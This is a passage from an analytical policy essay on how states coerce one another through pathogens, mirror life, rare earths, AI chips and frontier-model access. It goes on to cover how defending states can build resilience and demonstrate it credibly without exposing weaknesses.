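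Proof that makes a threat to release an engineered pathogen believable also helps the target defend itself, as it does when a hacker reveals hidden access to a power grid. A single dose of the attacker's vaccine would show scientists what it protects against, and they could start copying it. A secret vaccine is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for blackmail.

A surprise attack remains dangerous, especially if AI has shortened the time needed to prepare one. Even then, the leader could not be sure of its own safety, because pathogens mutate as they spread and its vaccine may become less effective. Clean air, masks and metagenomic sequencing would still help the victim, because they work without knowing in advance which pathogen the leader has prepared. A country that cannot make its own vaccines could also be coerced without an attack, since the leader could wait for a natural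 pandemic and demand concessions in return for doses.

### Mirror life

Most molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each of the main ones. Mirror life, which nobody has made yet, would be organisms, probably bacteria, that scientists built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror organisms. The UK government lists advances in mirror biology among its longer-term risks.

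Buterin says that his arguments about biological defence don't cover mirror life. Vaccines and existing treatments might fail against it, and tests designed for ordinary life might miss it. The formula for R assumes that people catch a disease from each other, but a mirror bacterium might also live in soil or water and infect people from there. A filter would still trap it, since filters stop particles by their size and movement, but nobody can filter the outdoors. Buterin thinks mirror life could not deliver a sudden and complete victory. If he is right, it would be less useful to an attacker who needs to win quickly, but after a release people could still have to live with the organism for decades.

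The organism has a serious flaw as an instrument of coercion. The state making the threat would share its target's soil, water and vulnerable immune systems, and might have no way to protect its own people or recall the organism. Only a government that seemed indifferent to its own survival could make the threat believable, and no defence now in prospect would greatly reduce the harm such a government could do. For this one danger, an agreement among states not to build the organism makes more sense than relying on defence, and every government has a selfish reason to accept one.

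## Economic coercion by a state that dominates AI and chips

A state can win concessions without attacking anyone by holding back something another country needs, such as vaccine doses. A state that dominates AI could do the same with chips, cloud computing and AI models, sometimes just by sending a letter to one of its own companies.

A state that dominates AI and chips could cut off something the defending state already relies on, such as the cloud service that stores its hospitals' records. It could also refuse access to something better, such as a new model that writes software far more cheaply. Resilience works much better against the first kind of coercion, because the defending state can store supplies, keep a backup and return to roughly where it was. It can't stockpile something it has never had, so to make up for a withheld gain it needs an alternative that is nearly as good, which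 means catching up. No defence can take away the growth that the leading state enjoys in the meantime.

A threat to cut off a country's access to an AI model can become more powerful as the country comes to depend on it. A country that can't use a model on the day of its release only misses out on the benefits. If the country's banks and ministries spend three years building their work around the model, withdrawing it would do real damage. A patient leading state might therefore offer generous access first and make demands later.

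### How a hub becomes leverage

The political scientists Farrell and Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how trade and communication links become a means of coercion. They argue that many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. Many liberals had instead expected globalisation to spread power across a loose web of connections. A bank, for example, gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use, so the largest system keeps growing.

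A state can exploit a hub if it has effective legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority. It can then collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They test the theory on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send one another payment instructions. SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012, which made it much harder for Iran to receive money for its oil. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) stresses that the hub's owner gains a bargaining advantage, which makes the hub useful for coercion.

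AI has similar hubs. Most developers train their models on chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and a handful of American companies sell access to the strongest models over the internet. The US government has authority over all these companies, and its Commerce Department can restrict exports quickly.

These hubs may not last. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares controls on AI with American attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Those attempts failed because encryption software spread freely worldwide, and the controls mainly hurt American companies. The strongest AI models are easier to control because they run on their developers' servers, and a foreign user would need a data centre to run a copy. But freely downloadable models keep improving, and some need much less hardware.

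### Rare earths

The clearest recent case of economic pressure was China's use of rare earth export controls against the United States, which has the leading AI companies. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it widened the controls, which for the first time covered some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Trump and President Xi Jinping reached an understanding in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the October measures for a year.

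Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that on 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the curbs, but only until 10 January 2027. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China also extended, to 27 January, its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China imposed that ban in December 2024, and most observers saw it as retaliation for American limits on chip technology. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the unsigned newsletter Global Rift, reports that the April 2025 licence requirements also remain in force. They cover the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets.

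China thus gained a truce and kept the ability to end it. China was also under pressure from American tariffs, so its export controls don't fully explain the truce. But the United States, despite its lead in AI, still depended on China for a few cheap metals. It had not found enough other suppliers to ignore the controls, and its officials were still urging other countries to diversify more than a year later.

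### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

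On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice. It requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and for sales of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) adds that data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must identify their end users. The rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects, since it closes a chokepoint and lets Washington see who is using the chips.

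The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* uses anonymous sources to describe the likely damage. Moonshot, a Beijing company that usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more per release if it loses all its overseas computing power, because data centres in China couldn't make up the shortfall. It has tried to rent more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Its rival Z.ai may have to postpone its next flagship model to 2027. It has released a smaller model with a new design that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

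The ban on chip sales mostly withholds a gain, while the November rule imposes a loss on companies that already rented the chips. Both are mainly attempts to slow China's AI projects. They are not coercion in the strict sense, because Washington has not publicly offered to lift them in return for a particular concession. But they show how long a country can take to replace a complicated product. China has had four years, a vast industrial base and strong reasons to hurry, and its companies still want American chips.

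The leverage that the United States and China have over each other may also restrain them. Trump suggested in November that, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If so, the restraint was limited, since the new rule came out the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi.

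### Frontier models

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its older models running.

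The government gave no detailed reasons, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. The company replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on security. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

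No public evidence suggests that Washington demanded anything from another country during those weeks. The partisan outlet Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post report that the administration refused to make an exception for America's closest allies. Such a refusal would fit a fear of hackers as well as a wish for leverage. The practical harm was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), a Dutch commentary, notes that the models were so new that probably no European company had built its whole business on them.

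The order still showed that customers might get little warning. Switching to another American company would not have been a reliable solution either. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved.

### What a stockpile buys

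A simple calculation shows how preparation reduces the damage from a cut-off. Suppose that losing an imported input costs a country 2 per cent of its annual output for every month it goes without, and that it needs nine months to find a substitute. The cut-off then costs 9 × 2 = 18 per cent of a year's output. A stockpile that lasts six months leaves only three months uncovered, so the cost falls to 6 per cent. In general, if m is the monthly cost, T the time needed to find a substitute and S the time the stockpile lasts,

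loss = m × max(0, T − S)

A loss of 2 per cent of annual output a month is severe. An economy produces about 8.3 per cent of its annual output in a month, so the country would lose almost a quarter of its normal production. Losing a single input would rarely do that much damage, but suddenly losing most cloud computing might.

The country could keep its loss below 6 per cent by reserving the stockpile for the half of uses that matter most. If those uses account for 80 per cent of the damage, the stock would cover them for all nine months, and the country would lose only the other 0.4 per cent a month. It could also arrange for an alternative supplier to meet half its needs within three months. It would use half of its stock in those three months and then draw on the rest at half speed, so the stock would last exactly until the full substitute arrived.

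| Preparation | Cost of the cut-off (share of a year's output) |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Substitute for half the need after three months | 12% |
| Six-month stockpile | 6% |
| Six-month stockpile, with the most important half of uses first | 3.6% |
| Six-month stockpile and the half substitute | 0% |

Stockpiles protect against some cut-offs better than others. Rare earths are easy to stockpile because they take up little space and keep for years. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, but those already installed keep working after an export ban, so a country's existing data centres act as a stockpile. Rented computing power and models available only over the internet cannot be stored, so S in the formula is zero and the defending state has to shorten T instead.

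### Suppliers, computing power and contracts

A second supplier shortens T only if the leading state can't cut off both. Using two American cloud companies protects a customer if one goes bankrupt, but not against a US government order. Moonshot had a similar problem because the many data centres it could rent from abroad all used American chips.

A country can also build data centres on its own territory or share them with allies. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published in June 2026, is meant to stop foreign governments from deciding whether Europe has access to important AI. A domestic data centre would keep running if foreign services were cut off, but it would still need foreign chips to expand or to replace old ones. If chips were cut off too, the country would lose computing capacity gradually instead of suddenly, which is a large improvement even without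 a domestic chip industry.

Open-weight models are the obvious fallback for a country cut off from foreign AI, and it can keep using them indefinitely once it has downloaded them. The better these models perform relative to the best closed ones, the less a cut-off would hurt. The country also needs enough of its own computing power to run them, and engineers who have already tested them in its hospitals and ministries.

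Contracts help least, because a court in the supplier's country won't make a company break an export ban. A promise of 90 days' notice would not have helped on 12 June. Contracts can still settle who pays for the disruption and require the supplier to return a customer's data in a usable form. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review the clauses on export controls, suspension and events outside either party's control. Technical arrangements matter more. The order could interrupt work at companies whose software automatically used Anthropic's newest model, but a system that fell back to an older model would have kept running.

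### Joint retaliation

All these measures lower q, the chance that coercion works. A group of countries could also raise K, the cost to the state that attempts it. *Collective Resilience* (Cha, 2023) proposes that the targets of Chinese economic pressure promise to retaliate together if China acts against any one of them, by restricting exports of goods for which China depends heavily on them. A small country could not deter China this way alone, but together these countries supply many goods that China would struggle to replace. Cha's 2026 book on the subject draws on a collection of more than 600 cases in which China put economic pressure on states, companies and individuals (Georgetown University, *China's Weaponization of Trade*).

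Despite its name, collective resilience is mostly deterrence by punishment, since the retaliation doesn't reduce the victim's losses. It also has the usual problem with punishment, which is that each member has to believe the others will accept losses for its sake. Drezner questions whether it is needed, because most of the countries that China has targeted have not made major changes in their alliances and have offered at most verbal or symbolic concessions. If economic pressure usually achieves so little, a retaliation pact might start expensive trade wars to prevent coercion that targets can already withstand.

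Against a state that dominates AI, the pact would need to include countries that control other parts of the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan, and Japan supplies many of the materials. An American government that tried to coerce all three countries would put its own AI industry at risk. But Taiwan and Japan also rely on the United States for their defence, so they may hesitate to threaten it. Their leverage would also shrink if a large AI lead helped the United States design substitutes faster.

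### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Since December 2023, the Anti-Coercion Instrument has given the European Union a legal basis for joint retaliation when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a policy change on the EU or a member. The EU can respond with tariffs and with limits on services, investment and public contracts.

The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The best opportunity came in January 2026, when Trump threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. The European Parliament called for using the instrument, but the EU chose to negotiate and Trump softened his threats. According to Politico's account, relayed by the Macedonian news site Denar, member states have to vote twice, once on whether coercion has taken place and again on how to respond. Each vote needs at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population.

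The procedure allows a minority to prevent any response. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* proposes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, should decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control of the response. The French edition, Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique*, also recommends that members share the costs of retaliation. This would address one reason members hesitate to retaliate, which is that a trade war with China would hurt a car-exporting country far more than most others.

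In October 2026 the leaders of France and Germany asked for a new instrument that could go as far as excluding a country from the EU's single market, as WAM's *France, Germany seek new EU rapid response tool against trade threats* (2026) reports. The Commission's measures would take effect unless a qualified majority voted against them. Under this rule, countries with little more than a third of the EU's population could let a response go ahead, whereas a similar minority can now block one. The Commission plans to present its proposal on 9 December.

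Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that Europe already has the tool it needs against coercion but lacks the political will to use it. The Greenland episode supports them, but political will is hard to separate from the voting rules, because a government that would never vote for retaliation might still decline to organise a majority against it. Until the EU changes those rules or uses the instrument once, a foreign government has good reason to discount the threat of retaliation.

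### Can middle powers afford it?

The main objection to economic resilience is that self-sufficiency costs too much for any country smaller than the United States or China, and even China has not achieved it in chips. Copying Taiwan's chip factories and America's AI companies would take vast sums and many years, and the copies would probably be worse than the originals.

The objection holds for self-sufficiency, but a country can avoid most of the damage for much less. Suppose, with invented figures, that making the input at home would cost an extra 1 per cent of output every year and would avoid an 18 per cent loss in a cut-off. Home production is then worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off is above about 5.6 per cent a year. If the country instead buys a six-month stockpile, a year's imports of the input cost 0.2 per cent of output, and storage and interest come to a tenth of the stock's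 value a year, then holding the stockpile costs 0.01 per cent of output a year. It saves 12 per cent in a cut-off, so it is worthwhile even if the annual chance is one in a thousand. The case for stockpiling chips is weaker. If a year's supply cost 1 per cent of output and the stock lost 40 per cent of its value annually, the chance of a cut-off would have to exceed about 1.7 per cent a year.

A partial defence can make a threat fail even if carrying it out would still hurt the target. Suppose the leading state demands a concession worth 10 per cent of the target's annual output. A government facing an 18 per cent loss may give in, while one facing a 6 per cent loss has reason to refuse. The leading state could reduce its demand to 5 per cent, so the stockpile limits the extortion without ending it. But making the threat would also cost the leading state money, because customers everywhere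 would start looking for other suppliers. If it loses the equivalent of 7 per cent of the target's output, no demand the target would accept is worth making. On these figures, the half substitute alone would not be enough, since it leaves a 12 per cent loss.

The risk of alarming other customers helps protect smaller countries. A concession from Portugal is worth much less than one from Germany, but bullying Portugal would alarm almost as many customers. This protection is weaker if the leading state can apply pressure quietly, for instance by delaying licences or giving one country's companies slower service. It is also weaker if the leading state cuts off several things at once, because a country prepared to lose only one would still suffer from losing the others.

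Withheld gains are harder to deal with, although a good fallback limits this loss too. Suppose the best AI raises output by 3 per cent a year, and a country without access to it uses open models that always stay six months behind. Its output would be about 1.5 per cent lower than with access, and the gap would not widen. If the best AI raised output by 20 per cent a year, the gap would be about 9 per cent. If the open models fell further and further behind, the gap would grow every year, and the leading state could demand more each time it offered access.

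## Showing that defences work without exposing weaknesses

A stockpile or a backup data centre changes a leading state's plans only if that state's leaders know about it and expect it to work. This is the third premise of the argument that resilience deters. Secret defences limit the damage from an attack but don't discourage one. However, if the defending state describes its defences in detail, it shows the attacker where to strike.

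### When to reveal a secret capability

Governments face the same problem with secret weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but tells nobody about it. The machine can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it. Many real secret weapons also stop working once the enemy understands them. If the United States could disable North Korean missiles through flaws in their electronics, North Korea could repair the flaws as soon as it learned of them.

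Green and Long recommend considering how unique a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme, CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet military command. It kept this secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. But in 1983 the United States revealed that it was listening to Soviet air defence radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. That ability was hardly unique, and changing codes and procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet forces.

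Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that revealing secrets during a long peacetime rivalry is worthwhile more often than earlier scholars thought, and support this with the history of American submarine hunting. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that surprise matters most in a war, while in a long rivalry a state also gains by impressing its allies and enemies.

Most civilian defences can be revealed safely because they are hard to counter and can be replaced. A grain store still feeds people after a rival learns of it, and a country can buy another generator if it loses one. A hacker can't do much about a valve that staff turn by hand. The main exceptions are in computer networks. Decoy machines and methods of detecting intruders lose their value once an attacker understands them, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker break in. AI also makes it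 harder to judge whether a rival could counter a defence, because a leading state might find in weeks a countermeasure that would have taken earlier rivals years.

In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that revealing a technology will help it spread to other countries. This risk matters less for defences, because a rival that copies another country's manual pumps, for example, gains no new means of attack.

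Holmes adds that secret equipment often performs badly because nobody has practised using it under realistic conditions. He also cites Henry Kissinger's view of deterrence as capability multiplied by will and by the enemy's belief in both. On this view, a defence has no deterrent effect if the enemy doesn't believe in it at all, however good it is.

### Outcomes and mechanisms

Holmes suggests revealing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked but feeding it false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

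A defending state can likewise publish outcomes, such as how quickly it restored electricity, and keep the mechanisms secret. Finland already publishes the amount of its emergency grain but not the locations.

| Defence | Outcome to show | Mechanism to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Time to restore electricity to most homes | Where the spare transformers are |
| Bank payments | Time to resume payments from backups | Where the backups are and who can reach them |
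| Hospital networks | Share of simulated attacks stopped | Methods of detection, unrepaired flaws |
| Food supply | Months of stock | Locations of warehouses |

Publishing outcomes can also help an attacker. A national average recovery time of two days may include a city that takes nine, and a government that publishes figures for each city shows its rival which one to threaten. Aggregate figures are safer, but they can also reveal weakness. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders. That figure doesn't help a hacker choose a bank, but it suggests that European banks in general are poorly protected. Publishing it may push the banks to improve but weaken deterrence somewhat until they do.

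### What a rival learns from an exercise

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a demonstration should change a rival's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival gives even odds that a country's grid could recover from a major attack in two days. The country holds an exercise in which engineers disconnect part of the grid and try to restore it. They succeed with probability 0.9 if the grid really can recover in two days, and with probability 0.3 if it can't. After a success, the rival's belief should be

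0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose the organisers stage the exercise, so that it would succeed with probability 0.8 even if the grid were weak. A success then raises the rival's belief that the grid is strong only to 0.53, because the rival would have expected a success anyway.

The effect on coercion depends on the figures in the earlier worked example, where successful coercion was worth 100 and an attempt cost 40. Suppose coercion works nine times in ten if the grid recovers slowly and three times in ten if it recovers quickly.

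| What the rival sees | Belief that the grid recovers in two days | Average value of attempting coercion |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 0.50 | 20 |
| A staged success | 0.53 | 18 |
| One demanding success | 0.75 | 5 |
| Two demanding successes | 0.90 | −4 |
| One demanding failure | 0.13 | 43 |

On these numbers, one good exercise makes coercion much less attractive, but it takes a second to deter it. The second has to be a separate test, for instance in another region and with a different scenario, because the rival would learn much less from a repeat of the same drill.

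A demanding exercise can also fail, which makes the country look weaker than if it had done nothing. On average, holding the exercise raises the rival's belief that the grid is strong to about 0.69 if the grid is strong, and lowers it to about 0.31 if the grid is weak. Countries with weak grids therefore have a reason to avoid demanding tests, and a rival may infer that a country that never holds one has a weak grid.

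### Exercises and stress tests

Exercises are the most visible way to demonstrate resilience, although the Nordic countries hold them mainly as preparation. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes an industry-wide simulation in October, in which British financial firms examined the effects of disruption at a global cloud provider. In December, British financial authorities plan to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable models). These exercises help officials find out who should call whom. But a rival would learn more from seeing a bank switch off its main data centre on a working day and keep its payments running, because that test could have failed.

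Stress tests are more systematic. Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, estimates how large banks would cope with a severe recession. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives results for each bank and for the group as a whole, so investors can compare banks. But all 32 banks did well in June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026). In *Stress testing the stress tests*, Vigna (2026) asks whether the tests are severe enough. A test that nearly every bank passes every year has a predictable result, as the staged exercise did.

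In October 2025 the Federal Reserve also asked for public comment on its stress-test models and scenario design (Federal Reserve, 2026). This openness is fairly safe because recessions don't adapt to what the Fed publishes. A hostile state could use the details of a cyber stress test to choose a different attack, so a government that runs one should publish how severe the test was but not the detailed scenario.

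The Bank of England is closer to this approach. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says the 2026 test covers disruption at cloud providers and other outside suppliers, with findings to be published by theme in summer 2027. The Bank also plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test. In the 2024 test, firms modelled the effects of a hypothetical disruption and discussed their responses in workshops. That is a good way to find gaps, but a sceptical rival would notice that the firms were estimating their own performance.

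### Simulated attacks and bug bounties

Tests by hired attackers provide stronger evidence that defences work. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), specialists study the methods that real attackers would use on a particular bank and then try them on its live systems. EU law requires the most important banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The Bank of England is updating its equivalent, CBEST, to reflect what attackers can now do.

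Outsiders learn less from these tests than they could. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU* notes their heavy focus on learning, and banks would probably be less willing to let the attackers try their hardest if failure meant public embarrassment. The security company DeepStrike says on its blog that the results include a summary of the test, a repair plan and an attestation from the authority. The attestation confirms that the bank completed a proper test, not that it kept the attackers out. Once the banks had made their repairs, authorities could also publish a few combined results, such as the share of attacks that banks detected within a day.

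Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. If a company offers a million dollars for a way into its payment system and nobody claims the money for two years, a rival learns something about how hard the system is to break into, but not how the company protects it. Cheap AI tools make an unclaimed reward more informative, because more people can look for flaws. But a state that finds a flaw may value it at far more than a million dollars and keep quiet, so an unclaimed reward is mainly evidence of how well the system resists ordinary criminals.

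### Recovery from real incidents

Governments can also publish how long it took to recover from real failures and attacks. A rival has less reason to suspect that these recoveries were staged, because the defender didn't choose when they happened. For example, customers of the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar could see its service return after the 2023 cyberattack. If the rival carried out the attack itself, it can compare what it tried with the results.

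Real incidents can't be scheduled, and most are too small to show how well a country would cope with a national emergency. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of AI. Supervisors could also collect recovery times from every serious outage and publish the typical figure each year. A steady fall in recovery times would impress a rival more than any single exercise, and it would be hard to fake across hundreds of firms.

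### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have used such proofs to show that software has a flaw. Publishing a flaw may help criminals, but a manufacturer told privately may do nothing about it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets the finder prove that a flaw exists without showing how to exploit it. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar method for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The proof reveals only the state of the blockchain before and after an attack, which might show a drained account, and hides the steps in between. The finder could use the proof to claim a bounty.

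A defending state would need to prove that attacks on its software fail. In principle, it could start by publishing a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. An outside body would then choose attacks at random from a large collection, and the state would prove that software with that fingerprint had withstood them. If 5 per cent of the attacks in the collection would work, the software would have a 0.6 per cent chance of withstanding 100 random ones.

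The proof would not cover attacks missing from the collection, which are the ones a leading state is most likely to have. It also couldn't show that the power station runs the same software or that staff don't share their passwords, so a country would still need inspectors to check.

The same mathematics could help a coercer, who normally can't prove hidden access to a network without helping the victim find it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a leading state could show it had a working attack while revealing much less. The victim would still learn which program was affected and could disconnect or replace it, so threats would be most dangerous against programs it can't do without.

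### Bluffing and spying

A state with weak defences might be tempted to exaggerate them. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) suggests that the United States could strengthen deterrence by hinting at capabilities that don't exist. In one well-known case, unnamed former officials claimed that the Pentagon rigged a missile defence test in 1984, and that the deception helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response (Los Angeles Times, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*). Congress's audit office, the GAO, reached a different conclusion. Its report *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits in the first two of four tests, but dropped the plan before the third. The interceptor did hit its target in the fourth, although the Army had made the target easier to see. The Pentagon never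 told Congress about the plan.

Bluffing is a poor strategy for civilian defences. A rival can't safely check whether a missile shield works, but it can test a water company's defences with a few cheap cyberattacks. The government's own voters and legislators would also believe the bluff, and might cut the budget for defences they thought were already good.

Suspicion of bluffing also hurts honest countries. In the grid example, suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the organisers staged the exercise. A success then raises its belief to only 0.62, rather than 0.75. Inviting foreign observers would reduce the suspicion, but they might notice things the host wants to hide.

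The rival will also study any exercise. It can see which backup links come into use and how long officials take to decide, then plan to attack the backups as well. The written results of a simulated attack on a bank are even more useful to it, since they describe how to get in. A government should therefore vary its exercises, keep very few copies of such reports, and publish outcomes only after the repairs.

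### How long a demonstration lasts

Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, describes the timing problem for new weapons. If a state reveals one too early, its rival has time to copy or counter it, but if the state waits too long, it loses the chance to influence the rival. A demonstration of cyber defence also goes out of date as AI models improve, even if the rival does nothing. In their May 2026 *joint statement on Frontier AI models and cyber resilience*, the Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury said that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve. The three authorities expected the risks to grow with each more advanced model.

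European rules allow three years between simulated attacks on a bank. The length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about 23-fold in that time if it doubled every eight months, as AISI estimates. A successful defence in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the bank could withstand an attack in the third.

Suppose that the rival is 75 per cent confident in a defence just after a successful test, that a major new model appears every four months, and that the defence doesn't improve.

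| Chance that the defence still works after each new model | Belief after one year | Belief after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (for example, detecting intruders) | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 95% (for example, restoring computers from backups) | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 99% (for example, running pumps by hand) | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The percentages are guesses, but the differences between the rows are probably real. Demonstrations of recovery stay valid longer than demonstrations of stopping attacks, because a recovery exercise can assume that the attacker has already broken in and destroyed the live systems. The attacker's skill then matters less, unless the attacker can also reach the backups.

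Testers can give simulated attackers a similar head start, such as staff passwords and a map of the network. If the bank still stops them, it has shown some margin of safety against models that don't exist yet. This matters most against a leading state that keeps its best model secret, because that state knows its tools are better than the testers' and will discount any test in which the attackers had to find their own way in.

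Defences can also improve between tests. One of Mahnken's criteria for revealing a capability is how quickly its owner can take the next step in the competition. A country that repairs its software within days can reveal more, because what its rival learns will soon be out of date. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors financial risks, expects frontier models to favour attackers in the short to medium term but eventually to strengthen defences, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). If that is right, demonstrations will lose credibility fastest in the next few years, when a defending state has most reason to make them. It would have to repeat its cyber tests after every major new model, while an exercise in running the waterworks by hand might stay convincing for several years.

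## Whether defence reassures a rival or provokes it

A rival that sees convincing proof of strong defences may give up on coercing the country that built them. But it may also suspect that the country is planning an attack, since an attacker needs protection from retaliation. The rival may then build more weapons or strike first, in which case the defences will have made the country less safe.

### The security dilemma

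This is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies. Germany's growing fleet in turn alarmed Britain, because a superior German fleet would have made an invasion possible.

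Jervis identifies two conditions that ease the security dilemma. One is that states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fixed forts can't be used to invade, so a country that relies on them protects itself without threatening its neighbours. A country that buys heavy tanks gives its neighbours warning that it may attack.

The other condition is that defence has the advantage, meaning a state can offset a dollar of its rival's offensive spending for less than a dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side must add half a unit of forces to feel as safe as before when the other adds one. If one state adds 100 units, its rival adds 50, the first state answers with 25, and the additions keep shrinking until the two have added about 200 units in total. If each side instead needs 1.2 units to offset one, the replies grow from 120 to 144, and the tenth is more than 600.

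Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell defence from offence | Most dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first in a crisis | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| States can tell defence from offence | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; build-ups give warning | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

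He admits that many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could only hit Israeli planes that came within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Leaders' beliefs also matter. In 1914 leaders expected attackers to win quickly and hurried to mobilise, although trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender. Leaders who believe that AI favours the attacker might hurry in the same way, even if they are wrong.

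Hacking with AI currently looks closest to the most dangerous world, because the same model can find flaws for both attackers and defenders, and European regulators expect attackers to benefit first. Water pumps that staff can run by hand belong in the safest world.

Resilience can also calm the state that has it. Jervis argues that states that can survive a broken promise or a surprise attack don't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of unrest on the Continent because it was an island, while Austria, with strong powers on its borders, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. But Jervis makes an exception for a state that becomes invulnerable by growing much stronger than the others, because it can exploit them safely. A leading state with strong defences would be in that position.

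### Why city defences looked threatening

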